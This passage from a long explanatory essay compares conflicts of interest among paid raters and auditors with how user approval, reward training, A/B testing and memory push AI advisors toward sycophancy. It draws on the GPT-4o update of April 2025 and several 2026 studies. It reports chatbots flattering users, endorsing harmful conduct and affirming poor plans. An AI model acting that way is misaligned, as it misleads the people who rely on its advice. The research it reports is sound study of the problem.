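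Investor-paid agencies also lack the private information that issuers share with the agencies they hire, and Egan-Jones worked from public sources. Fazeli counted 843 ratings that agencies assigned when a bond was issued. Moody's produced 89 percent of them and Egan-Jones almost none, so buyers of a new bond usually had to decide without Egan-Jones's opinion.

### What paying investors want

An investor who is deciding whether to buy a bond wants an accurate rating. One who already owns the bond (a long position) gains if a high rating raises its price, and one who has bet that the price will fall (a short position) gains from a low rating. An agency that knows its subscribers' positions can tell which rating would please them.

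In January 2013 the SEC sanctioned Egan-Jones for false statements in its registration filings, including a claim that it did not know whether its subscribers held long or short positions. Staff did know some clients' positions, and at least three times the information reached Sean Egan, the founder and main analyst. The SEC's case, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* summarizes it, was about the false statements and does not establish that any rating was biased.

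Leo Tang, Marietta Peytcheva and Pei Li, who wrote the summary, ran an experiment to test whether knowing a client's position could bias a rating. Graduate business students played the analysts. Each received the output of a rating model for two companies, one above investment grade and one below, and learned whether an important client was long or short. For both companies, the students gave higher ratings when the client was long and lower ratings when it was short. The bias was smaller when they believed that the company's other investors were sophisticated and would examine the rating.

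The participants were students rather than professional analysts, and nobody's career depended on the result. But the experimenters assigned the client's position, so the experiment, unlike most evidence on ratings, shows that the client's interest caused the difference.

Capital rules give insurers another reason to want high ratings. The NAIC, the insurance regulators' association, sorts ratings into six categories to set the capital charge on each bond. At the time of Fazeli's study, an insurer holding $100 million of bonds needed $0.4 million of capital if they were rated A-minus or better, $1.3 million if they were rated BBB-plus to BBB-minus, and $4.6 million if they were rated BB-plus to BB-minus. An insurer would therefore like a highly rated bond that pays as much interest as a riskier one.

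Fazeli tested whether Egan-Jones supplied such ratings. He sorted the bonds in each regulatory category by yield and looked at 768 ratings that Egan-Jones gave to recently issued bonds in the three safest categories. With the issuer's finances and the bond's features held constant, the odds of a better rating category were about 2.8 times as high for the quarter of bonds with the highest yields as for the quarter with the lowest. One would expect the opposite, because a high yield usually means that investors see more risk. Moody's ratings showed no significant effect of this kind.

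The evidence for Fazeli's explanation is weaker than the evidence for the pattern. If Egan-Jones wanted to save insurers capital, it should have been most generous to bonds at BB-plus, where one notch would lift them to investment grade and cut the capital charge by more than two-thirds. It was, if anything, less generous there than elsewhere. There was a weak sign of generosity at the next boundary up, between BBB-plus and A-minus, but a bond's yield made no difference there.

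The same data are also evidence against the idea that investor-paid ratings are always stricter. Among bonds in the three safest categories, Moody's was more likely than Egan-Jones to give a low rating. Strobl and Xia had found the issuer-paid agency more lenient, but they compared Egan-Jones with S&P rather than Moody's, and over a different period.

For AI advisors, this evidence matters more than the evidence on issuers, because the person who reads the advice often pays for it. The café owner who already wants to open a second café is like an investor who already owns the bond. Making the reader pay produces accuracy only if the reader wants accuracy, and no one else reads her chatbot's advice to check it.

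### The Franken amendment

In 2010 Senator Al Franken proposed to let issuers go on paying for ratings of structured securities but to stop them from choosing who gave the first one. The Senate included his plan in the version of the Dodd-Frank bill that it passed in May. It would have worked as follows:

1. The SEC sets up a board on which investors hold most of the seats.
2. Rating agencies apply to the board to join a pool of qualified agencies.
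3. A bank that wants a rating for a new structured security asks the board, which assigns an agency from the pool. The board may use a lottery, a rota or some other method, but it may not consider which agency the bank would prefer.
4. The bank pays the assigned agency a reasonable fee, whatever the grade.
5. The board reviews each agency's record every year.
6. The bank may buy more ratings from agencies of its own choice.

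The fourth step removes the incentive to lie in Bolton and colleagues' model. In the boom example, a false "Good" earned the agency a fee of 1 and carried an expected loss of 0.8, so lying was profitable. An assigned agency earns the 1 whatever rating it gives, so a lie gains it nothing and still puts its future business at risk.

A pure lottery would weaken that second part, though. An agency that gets its share of the work regardless of its record loses little if it is exposed and gains little from careful analysis. It therefore has little reason to work hard, even though it has no reason to lie. The annual review was meant to supply a reason to work hard, provided the board gave more work to agencies with better records.

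Congress replaced the plan with section 939F of the final act, which ordered the SEC to study the idea and report on it first. Under the section, which is still in the U.S. Code, the SEC "shall" then set up an assignment system by rule, "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate". It must use Franken's system unless it decides that another would serve investors better. The section sets no deadline for the rule, and the words "necessary or appropriate" gave the SEC room to argue that it didn't have to write the rule at all.

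Congress also listed questions for the study, which the SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) put to the public. They included how to set the fees, whether the plan raised constitutional problems, and moral hazard, the danger that investors would treat an assigned rating as government-approved and stop checking for themselves.

The study was due in July 2012, and the SEC released it that December. According to the law firm Orrick, the study considered three options: an assignment system, changes to the existing program that gives rival agencies the data on a deal, and other ways of paying agencies. It recommended only that the SEC hold a roundtable where supporters and critics could discuss them. The SEC held one in May 2013 but has never issued the rule.

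The study gave several reasons for doubt, including that some agencies might not apply to join the pool and that the market might change little even if most did. The second concern was serious at the time because S&P, Moody's and Fitch had issued about 94 percent of the outstanding ratings of structured securities, so a board would mostly have been choosing among the same three firms. Their share has since fallen, so a board would have more choice today.

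The study also warned that banks could still shop for the additional ratings. The harm would depend on which rating counts. Under the NAIC's rules, as Fazeli describes them, an insurer's capital charge is based on the lower of two ratings, or the second lowest of three or more. If the board's agency gave a bond BB-plus, adding one BBB from a more lenient agency would change nothing. Adding two would make BBB the second lowest, so the assigned rating would no longer count. A regulator could prevent this by always counting the assigned rating.

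A harder problem is that the assigned agency might still hope to sell the same bank an additional rating on its next deal, so the plan would have weakened the link between leniency and income without removing it. Nobody has tried the plan on ratings, so evidence about taking the choice away from the party being judged has to come from other fields.

### When insurance regulators hired their own assessor

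In 2009, US insurance regulators went further and stopped using agencies' ratings for some securities. The NAIC (2024) explains that the market had lost confidence in the agencies' ratings of mortgage securities and that mass downgrades directly affected insurers' capital charges. In November, the NAIC chose the investment manager PIMCO to estimate losses on residential mortgage securities instead. PropertyCasualty360 (2009) reported that insurers had complained that the agencies undervalued these holdings.

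The new system changed both who made the assessment and what it measured. Suppose a security promises $100 and the insurer has already written it down to $60. An agency would rate it very low, because investors will almost certainly not receive the full $100. But if the new assessor expects it to pay $65, the insurer faces no further expected loss, so the capital charge is minimal.

That is partly reasonable, because the insurer has already absorbed the first $40. But if the $65 is an average of two equally likely outcomes, $80 and $50, the insurer has an even chance of losing another $10, and capital exists to cover such losses.

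*Regulatory reform and risk-taking* (Becker and Opp, 2013) identifies the flaw in the reform, which is that it required enough capital to cover expected losses but not bad outcomes. By 2012, insurers needed $3.73 billion of capital for their mortgage securities, instead of the $19.36 billion the old system would have required. The paper compared mortgage securities with other assets that the reform did not affect and, according to its abstract, found that insurers took more risk in response.

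The effect lasted. *Regulatory Forbearance in the U.S. Insurance Industry* (Becker, Opp and Saidi, 2020) found that mortgage securities made up 40 percent of insurers' high-yield (junk) holdings by 2015, mainly because insurers had become less willing to sell the poorly rated securities they already owned.

Insurers' holding on to distressed mortgage securities had some benefit, because forced sales in a crisis push prices down for everyone. Hanley and Nikolova (2021), in *Rethinking the Use of Credit Ratings in Capital Regulations*, found that the reform made insurers less likely to sell these securities, to sell other bonds just to book a profit, or to raise outside money. But the reform also let insurers buy more low-rated mortgage securities while holding much less capital against them.

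The leniency came from the regulators' formula for turning forecasts into capital charges. None of these findings shows that the new assessor's forecasts were wrong. Issuers no longer influenced the assessment, but insurers still wanted low charges, and their regulators granted them during a crisis. A public body that buys its own assessments therefore needs some protection from the industry it supervises, just as an agency needs protection from its clients.

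Public assessors can be more lenient than rating agencies in some areas and stricter in others. *NAIC's Updated Grid and Bond Designations* (2026), by AAM, a firm that manages insurers' investments, noted that as of January 2026 the NAIC's assessments still gave insurers better capital treatment than agency ratings would. But the NAIC also plans to start modeling collateralized loan obligations itself on December 31, 2026, and AAM's *A New Era for Insurer Investments* forecasts significantly higher charges on the lower-rated slices, with little change for AAA. The NAIC has intervened less in private ratings. Its guidance says that staff who challenge a rating cannot override it alone.

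### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of assigned and centrally paid judges comes from audits of industrial pollution in India. Since 1996, certain factories in Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures their pollution and reports to the state's pollution control board. The factory chose the auditor and paid the fee, as an issuer does with a rating agency.

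The system already had safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and the board could strike them off for false reports. No audit firm could serve the same factory for more than three years in a row, a stricter limit than the EU's four years for rating agencies. Even so, everyone involved thought the audits were unreliable. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about $800 to carry out. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

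Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative at 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left 240 factories, chosen at random, under the old system. For the other 233 they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of about $900.
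- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, typically within ten days or so.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also rechecked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. For soot and dust from boiler chimneys, auditors under the old system reported 7 percent of factories as over the legal limit, while the rechecks put 59 percent over it. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, where they would show compliance and still look plausible.

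| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' soot readings just below the limit (75 to 100 percent of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Rechecked soot readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Excess of "compliant" readings in audits over rechecks, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent but did not end them, as the remaining cluster of readings below the soot limit shows.

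About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less than those under the old one, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's summary for policymakers, *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, reports a 28 percent cut in "air and water pollutants" without separating the two. The average also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories under the old system. The strictest cap on their readings roughly halves the estimated effect, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the readings were genuine.

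The share of factories within the legal limits barely rose, because the factories that cleaned up were the worst polluters. Accurate reports changed behavior only where the board was likely to act on them. The board threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

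### Which of the four changes mattered

Each factory in the experiment got all four changes or none, because the sample was too small to test them separately. The experiment therefore cannot show what either random assignment or central payment would achieve without the other.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system than at a factory under the old one. So the improvement did not come from better auditors joining the scheme, or from extra income that made a firm more careful everywhere.

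The higher fee alone is also an unlikely explanation. It was about $420 more than auditors usually received, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real readings would have cost an auditor who had been inventing them about $520 more. Without rechecks, that auditor would have made more money by continuing to invent them.

The accuracy bonus began a year after the other changes, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution at the factories under the new system had been drifting down, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the bonus started. It did not jump at the other factories. But the researchers had not randomized the timing, and the auditors also learned at that point how their first year's work had been scored, which may have made the rechecks feel more real. There is also weak evidence that rechecks themselves help, because auditors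 at factories under the old system became more accurate after engineers had rechecked one of their clients.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Rechecks are weak if factories still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency still attracts clients. If factories are assigned an auditor but can bargain over the fee, it may not cover the work. The experiment did not establish this argument, but it fits what happened before the reform, when rotation and the threat of losing a certificate had not kept auditors honest.

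*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report by the same team on the wider project, describes a second trial in which government inspections rose from about two a year to four. Inspectors found more violations, but preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

Gujarat began assigning auditors at random across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, so that neither the factory nor an official can influence the choice, and the factory pays a fixed price. This resembles Franken's plan, in which the party being judged pays but does not choose. J-PAL describes the change but gives no figures on whether audits stayed accurate once factories were paying again. The original trial lasted only two years, which may have been too short for auditors and recheckers to start colluding.

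Rating agencies would be harder to recheck than pollution auditors. An engineer can repeat a chimney measurement ten days later, but a bond may default years after it is rated. A regulator could pay a second team of analysts to rate a random sample of deals from the same data, but that would only compare one opinion with another. It could judge an agency's accuracy only over many bonds and several years, so a bonus like Gujarat's would be slow to pay and easy to dispute. Learning to rate a complicated borrower also takes longer than learning to sample a chimney, and Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments in such fields should last more than a year.

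## How users' approval shapes an AI advisor's answers

Users' approval can shape an AI advisor's later answers when the company trains the next version on answers that users liked, or releases whichever version brings the most users back. A chatbot that stores information about its users can also tailor its answers to them.

### From comparisons to a reward

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Companies then train it further to turn it into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this further training for ChatGPT. OpenAI first trains the model to imitate ideal answers written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring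 ones less likely.

Some training signals reward correct or safe answers, while preference training rewards answers that people like. Typically, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and can then score far more answers than people could read.

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952. Each answer has a score *r*, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is:

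P(A preferred to B) = exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) / [exp(*r*<sub>A</sub>) + exp(*r*<sub>B</sub>)]

Only the gap between the two scores matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the odds that raters choose answer A. For example, the café owner wants to put her savings into a second café. In answer A, the advisor calls the plan bold, and in answer B, it asks why the first café loses money. If raters pick A 55 percent of the time, the gap is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20.

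### How training enlarges a small preference

A model that pursued this reward alone would always give answer A, because A scores higher, if only slightly. Developers usually prevent such extremes by subtracting a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The reward model is only reliable for answers like those the raters saw, so a model that drifts far may collect high scores for bad answers. Training then tries to maximize the average reward minus *β* times the drift, where *β* is the weight of the penalty. If developers measure drift in the standard way (the Kullback-Leibler divergence), the best possible result has a simple form:

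new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(*r*/*β*)

With two possible answers, training multiplies the original odds of the higher-rated one by exp(gap/*β*), where *β* is the penalty weight. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the gap of 0.20 multiplies the odds by about 7.4. A model that praised the café plan half the time before training would praise it about 88 percent of the time afterward.

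| Raters who prefer the affirming answer | Final share of affirming answers, penalty weight 1 | Penalty weight 0.2 | Penalty weight 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
| 55% | 55% | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 60% | 88% | 98% |

With a weight of 1, this model affirms as often as the raters preferred affirmation. With a lower weight, it exaggerates their preference, because training favors the higher-scoring answer in every conversation instead of matching the raters' proportions.

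Real training may stop well short of this optimum. The model can also give more than two answers, including a warm one that still includes a question about the losses, and other reward signals may favor that answer.

### What raters and AI judges reward

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examines three collections of human choices to measure how strongly real raters prefer agreement. The research comes from Meta, which makes AI models. An AI grader placed each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. It also judged whether the user's claim deserved agreement, so that agreeing with a correct user would not count as sycophancy. In a check on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of human labels 92 percent of the time.

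| Collection | Preferred answer was more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (crowdworkers who imagined that the request was theirs) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena (members of the public who voted on answers) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment (raters in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

When two answers differed in agreeableness, raters therefore chose the more agreeable one about 59 percent of the time in the first two collections and 52 percent in the third. Much of that agreement was deserved. In HH-RLHF, the margin in favor of agreeable answers was 14.5 percentage points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the claim was an invalid one about morals or relationships. But for invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while Community Alignment's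 raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their data weaken the simple explanation that models flatter because raters generally like agreement. That seems right, but a weak preference could still have a large effect after training, as the 55 percent example shows. They didn't train a model on these collections, so they couldn't measure this effect. The Chatbot Arena result is the most worrying for an AI advisor, because people often ask for advice about their conduct and relationships.

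Companies can also replace human raters with an AI judge that scores answers against written criteria. The same team chose 20 admirable values, such as empathy and supportiveness, because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophantic answers. Without mentioning sycophancy, they asked a Claude model to write criteria for each value. Some of the criteria still rewarded sycophancy, including those for social harmony, which favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

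The researchers then trained a small Llama model on each set of criteria, and on an opposite set that played down the same value. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to emphasize a value agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposite set. The gap was a third of a percentage point at step 10 and was still growing between steps 500 and 1,000. It went in the same direction for all 20 values and was largest for supportiveness, at six points. When the team picked 20 values at random instead, the gaps went both ways. So careless criteria can teach sycophancy, but the experiment used one small model and can't show how often this happens in commercial products.

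### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of users' approval making a chatbot worse is an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The new version flattered users. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI said the new version also validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions.

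*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reconstructs the decision, drawing on New York Times interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave these to some of its users in a live comparison, or A/B test. The winner was a version known internally as HH. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees.

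A team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought that it felt off. Accounts differ on what the testers objected to. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team found HH too eager to validate users, and three employees told them that the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. In both accounts, staff raised doubts and managers released HH because the users' results looked good.

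OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy that might have backed up the doubters. Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

Users began complaining right away. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. That version, from late March, had problems too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost improvements in math, science and coding.

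OpenAI had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how such dilution could work. Suppose the main signal scores the candid answer to the café owner 0.30 higher than the affirming one, while the thumbs signal scores the affirming answer 0.20 higher. The penalty weight is 0.1, and the model starts out equally likely to give either answer. Trained on the main signal alone, it would affirm the plan 5 percent of the time. If the company averages the two signals equally, the candid answer still scores 0.05 higher, but the model affirms the plan 38 percent of the time.

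OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the separate changes. The employees who spoke to the Times also said the problem came from giving too much weight to exchanges that users had liked, though they presumably relied on the same internal investigation.

Users in the A/B test liked a version that the public quickly rejected. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that becomes tiresome, but it would help less with bad advice whose harm appears late. The café owner can click thumbs-up within seconds, but she may need a year to learn that the second café loses money too, and she may then blame the location rather than the advice.

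### What is known about commercial motives

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Some colleagues wondered why that mattered. By April 2025, the share of users who returned daily or weekly had become an important measure for the company.

Commercial pressure was even clearer that October. GPT-5, released in August, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users found it cold. According to four employees, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users and that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that users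 revolted when OpenAI retired GPT-4o altogether in early 2026.

The Times investigation reported that OpenAI trained the model partly on users' likes and used return rates to help choose among finished versions. This doesn't show that OpenAI set out to flatter people for money. Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that the company watches whether users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return rates do measure usefulness, but they may also measure flattery. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the investigation as showing that OpenAI optimized the chatbot specifically to boost interaction, which is a broader claim than the Times's details support.

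Choosing the version of an AI advisor that users return to most can have much the same effect as training it on their approval, even if nobody intends it. Suppose a company tests five versions that differ at random in how much they flatter users, and flattery has a correlation of 0.5 with return rates. The version with the highest return rate will be, on average, 0.58 standard deviations more flattering than the typical version. In the same way, an issuer that collects several honest ratings and publishes only the best ends up with an inflated rating.

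The evidence on advertising is weaker. OpenAI announced its test of advertisements in January 2026, nine months after the HH update, so advertising revenue did not cause that episode. Advertisements give the company another reason to want frequent visits, but it is conjecture that they have since made its advice more flattering. The Decoder also mentions a leaked strategy paper from January 2025 that presented ChatGPT as a "super assistant" competing with human interaction. The paper is evidence of commercial ambition, but it doesn't show what the company was willing to sacrifice for it.

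### What memory adds

Many assistants now keep notes on their users and insert those notes into later conversations. A note that the café owner has dreamed since childhood of running a chain could help a chatbot understand her question, but it also indicates which answer she would like to hear.

In 2025 OpenAI wrote that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues have since found a broad effect in an experiment on 14 models. They wrote 3,298 messages from invented users, each with a known profile, to elicit sycophantic agreement from the models. They then compared each model's answers to the same message with and without extra context.

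| What the model saw before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| A one-paragraph profile of the user | +7.0 points |
| The profile, then a long conversation typical of that user | +3.5 points |
| The profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.4 points |
| A long conversation with personal content, no profile | +1.7 to +2.6 points |
| A long technical conversation, no profile | −1.5 points |

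The profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by between 0.3 points (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 21.4 points (GPT-4o Mini). Someone else's profile made little difference, so the models were responding to facts about this user, not just to the presence of a profile. Personal conversation had some effect even when it came from a different invented user, perhaps because it made the exchange more social. The profile's effect was just as large when the user's claim had high stakes.

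The profiles were tidy, synthetic and placed where they would have the most influence, while real memories are often sparse or out of date. The experiment therefore measures how sensitive models are to such information, and the effect in everyday use may be smaller. The results still suggest leaving the profile out when a question calls for correction or disagreement, a fairly easy precaution that the researchers also propose.

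### Companies' stated policies

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavior problems block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. It also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) cites the document's commitment to optimize answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The meaning of this commitment depends largely on who decides which time is beneficial. An outsider can't check whether OpenAI keeps it without seeing the reward signals and the criteria OpenAI uses to choose between model versions.

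OpenAI revised the document that October, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. A model should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks for a particular perspective. It should not assume the user wants one based on what it thinks they want to hear, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The model may give the café owner the best case for her plan if she asks for it, but it should tell her about the losses if she merely sounds hopeful.

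Another passage criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". According to the passage, the model should consider how users might respond to overlooked consequences or a chance to reconsider, but leave the decision to them. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this passage in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and considers the new document similar in philosophy to the old one. He objects that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. For sycophancy, the hard cases are those where the user has a defensible plan and strongly wants to hear it praised.

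The revision also covers memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that, under the new rule, a model should not use what it knows about someone "merely because it is available", and users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. The profile experiment tested almost exactly this comparison, and all 14 models, including four from OpenAI, did worse with the profile. But these models predate the rule, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

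### How sycophantic the models are

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, without any profile, the rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18 percent for the best of the 14 models to 47.88 percent for the worst. Some of the Claude models were close to zero. The messages were meant to provoke sycophancy, so 48 percent is not an estimate of how often that model flatters people in ordinary use. But the companies behind these models all sell the technology to users in some form, so the range shows that neither the technology nor selling it to users makes the higher rates unavoidable.

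Inappropriate agreement also varied with the user's manner, averaging 14.0 percent across the models when the user seemed open to disagreement and 34.2 percent when the user did not.

Developers have since replaced the newest models in that test, which were of the generation of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's published scores are also a few generations old. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested how often OpenAI's models followed the whole Model Spec on 596 prompts. GPT-4o complied in 72 percent of cases, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 percent and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 percent. Sycophancy is only one of the many things the test covers, so a model could improve its total while flattering users as much as before. The prompts were also simple everyday requests, and the grader was GPT-5 Thinking, which got the highest score.

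Scores from different sycophancy tests are hard to compare because researchers measure different things. Some ask "Are you sure?" and count how often a model abandons a correct answer, while others describe a user and check whether the model's opinions shift toward that user's. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, identified five such approaches and found that none of the studies they reviewed measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. That gap matters more for tone than for false statements, which mislead a user whether or not they sound like flattery.

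LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy* describes an MIT project that is trying to measure "numerical" and "verbal" sycophancy separately across leading models. An advisor would show numerical sycophancy by raising its forecast of the second café's sales toward the owner's guess, and verbal sycophancy by praising her vision while leaving the forecast alone. The project has not yet reported results. Raphaël Raux, one of its researchers, said that developers reveal little about how they adjust sycophancy in their models or whether the adjustments help.

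## Whether users prefer affirmation, and what it does to them

Preference training can only amplify a preference people already have, so it matters how much users want affirmation and whether it harms them. Two large studies from 2026 seem to disagree on both points. In one, affirming chatbots made people more certain they were right, less willing to apologize and more eager to use the chatbots again. In the other, an ordinary, somewhat sycophantic chatbot moved people away from their first inclinations, and making it more sycophantic made it slightly less popular.

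### How often chatbots side with the user

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 AI models with human advisers on 3,027 personal questions. The human answers came from advice columnists and popular Reddit replies. An AI grader judged whether each answer explicitly approved or disapproved of what the person had done or planned, or did neither. Among the human answers that took a side, 39 percent approved.

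The study's best-known result is that the models affirmed users "49% more often than humans". The figure is a difference in percentage points, but Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a chatbot is 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm a user's view. That would mean the models approved about 58 percent of the time. The counts for each model in the 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' study put approval between 77 and 94 percent. The average is 87 percent, which is 48 points above the human rate and more than double it. The Decoder also reports gaps of 38 to 55 points.

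The extra point seems to come from a second set of questions. Stanford University (2026) explains that the 49 percent figure also covers posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, so the human approval rate was zero by design, and a percentage increase over zero can't be calculated. The models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these cases.

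The approval rates for the personal questions exclude the majority of answers, which took no side. Across all answers to those questions, humans approved in 12 percent and disapproved in 19 percent, while the models approved in 25 percent on average and disapproved in only 3 percent. The models therefore differ from humans most in how rarely they tell people they are wrong. Some of that gap may come from the human sample, since replies that win votes on Reddit can be blunter than what a friend would say.

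Cheng and colleagues also gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful conduct, such as lying about when documents were sent or pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work. When the models took a side, they approved of the conduct 47 percent of the time on average. In the 2025 counts, the rate ranged from 22 percent for a small Qwen model to 71 percent for DeepSeek's model. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since replaced most of them.

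### Approval after a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants to see what such approval does to people. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute taken from the Reddit forum. In one dispute, a man announces his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. Forum users had judged him to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that either took his side or agreed with the forum users.

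In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to either approve or disapprove of the user's conduct.

| Effect of approval, compared with disapproval | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
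| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologize or make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |

Participants also trusted the approving chatbot more. In the live chats, they rated its answers 9 percent higher in quality and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. Neither a friendlier tone nor being told that a person had written the reply changed the effect on their judgment.

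The experiment compared approval with strong disapproval. The researchers told the disapproving chatbot to view the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", while staying polite. No participants were given a balanced chatbot or no chatbot at all, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from approval hardening people and how much from condemnation softening them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral version and explain that readers often took neutral answers as approval.

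It is also unclear how many participants in the live chats were mistaken in thinking they were right, since the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, in which either side might have a case. The imagined disputes give firmer evidence of bad advice, because the forum had judged the user to be in the wrong.

### Thirty decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the comparison that Cheng and colleagues lacked. Their 1,510 participants each made ten decisions from a list of 30 that economists often study. These included dividing money between a savings account and the stock market, forecasting a company's earnings, and estimating a tax bill. Most of the decisions carried real payments.

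In one of the tasks, a participant has $3 and can send any part of it to a stranger. The amount sent doubles, but there is a 10 percent chance that it is lost. The participant first says whether they lean toward sending a lot or a little. They then either decide at once or spend about three minutes discussing the choice with a chatbot that knows their leaning. The researchers wrote one version of the chatbot to resemble ordinary consumer products and told the other version to help people feel confident in their leaning.

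The ordinary version was already sycophantic. On average, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. In all 30 tasks, it agreed and flattered more than it disagreed or criticized.

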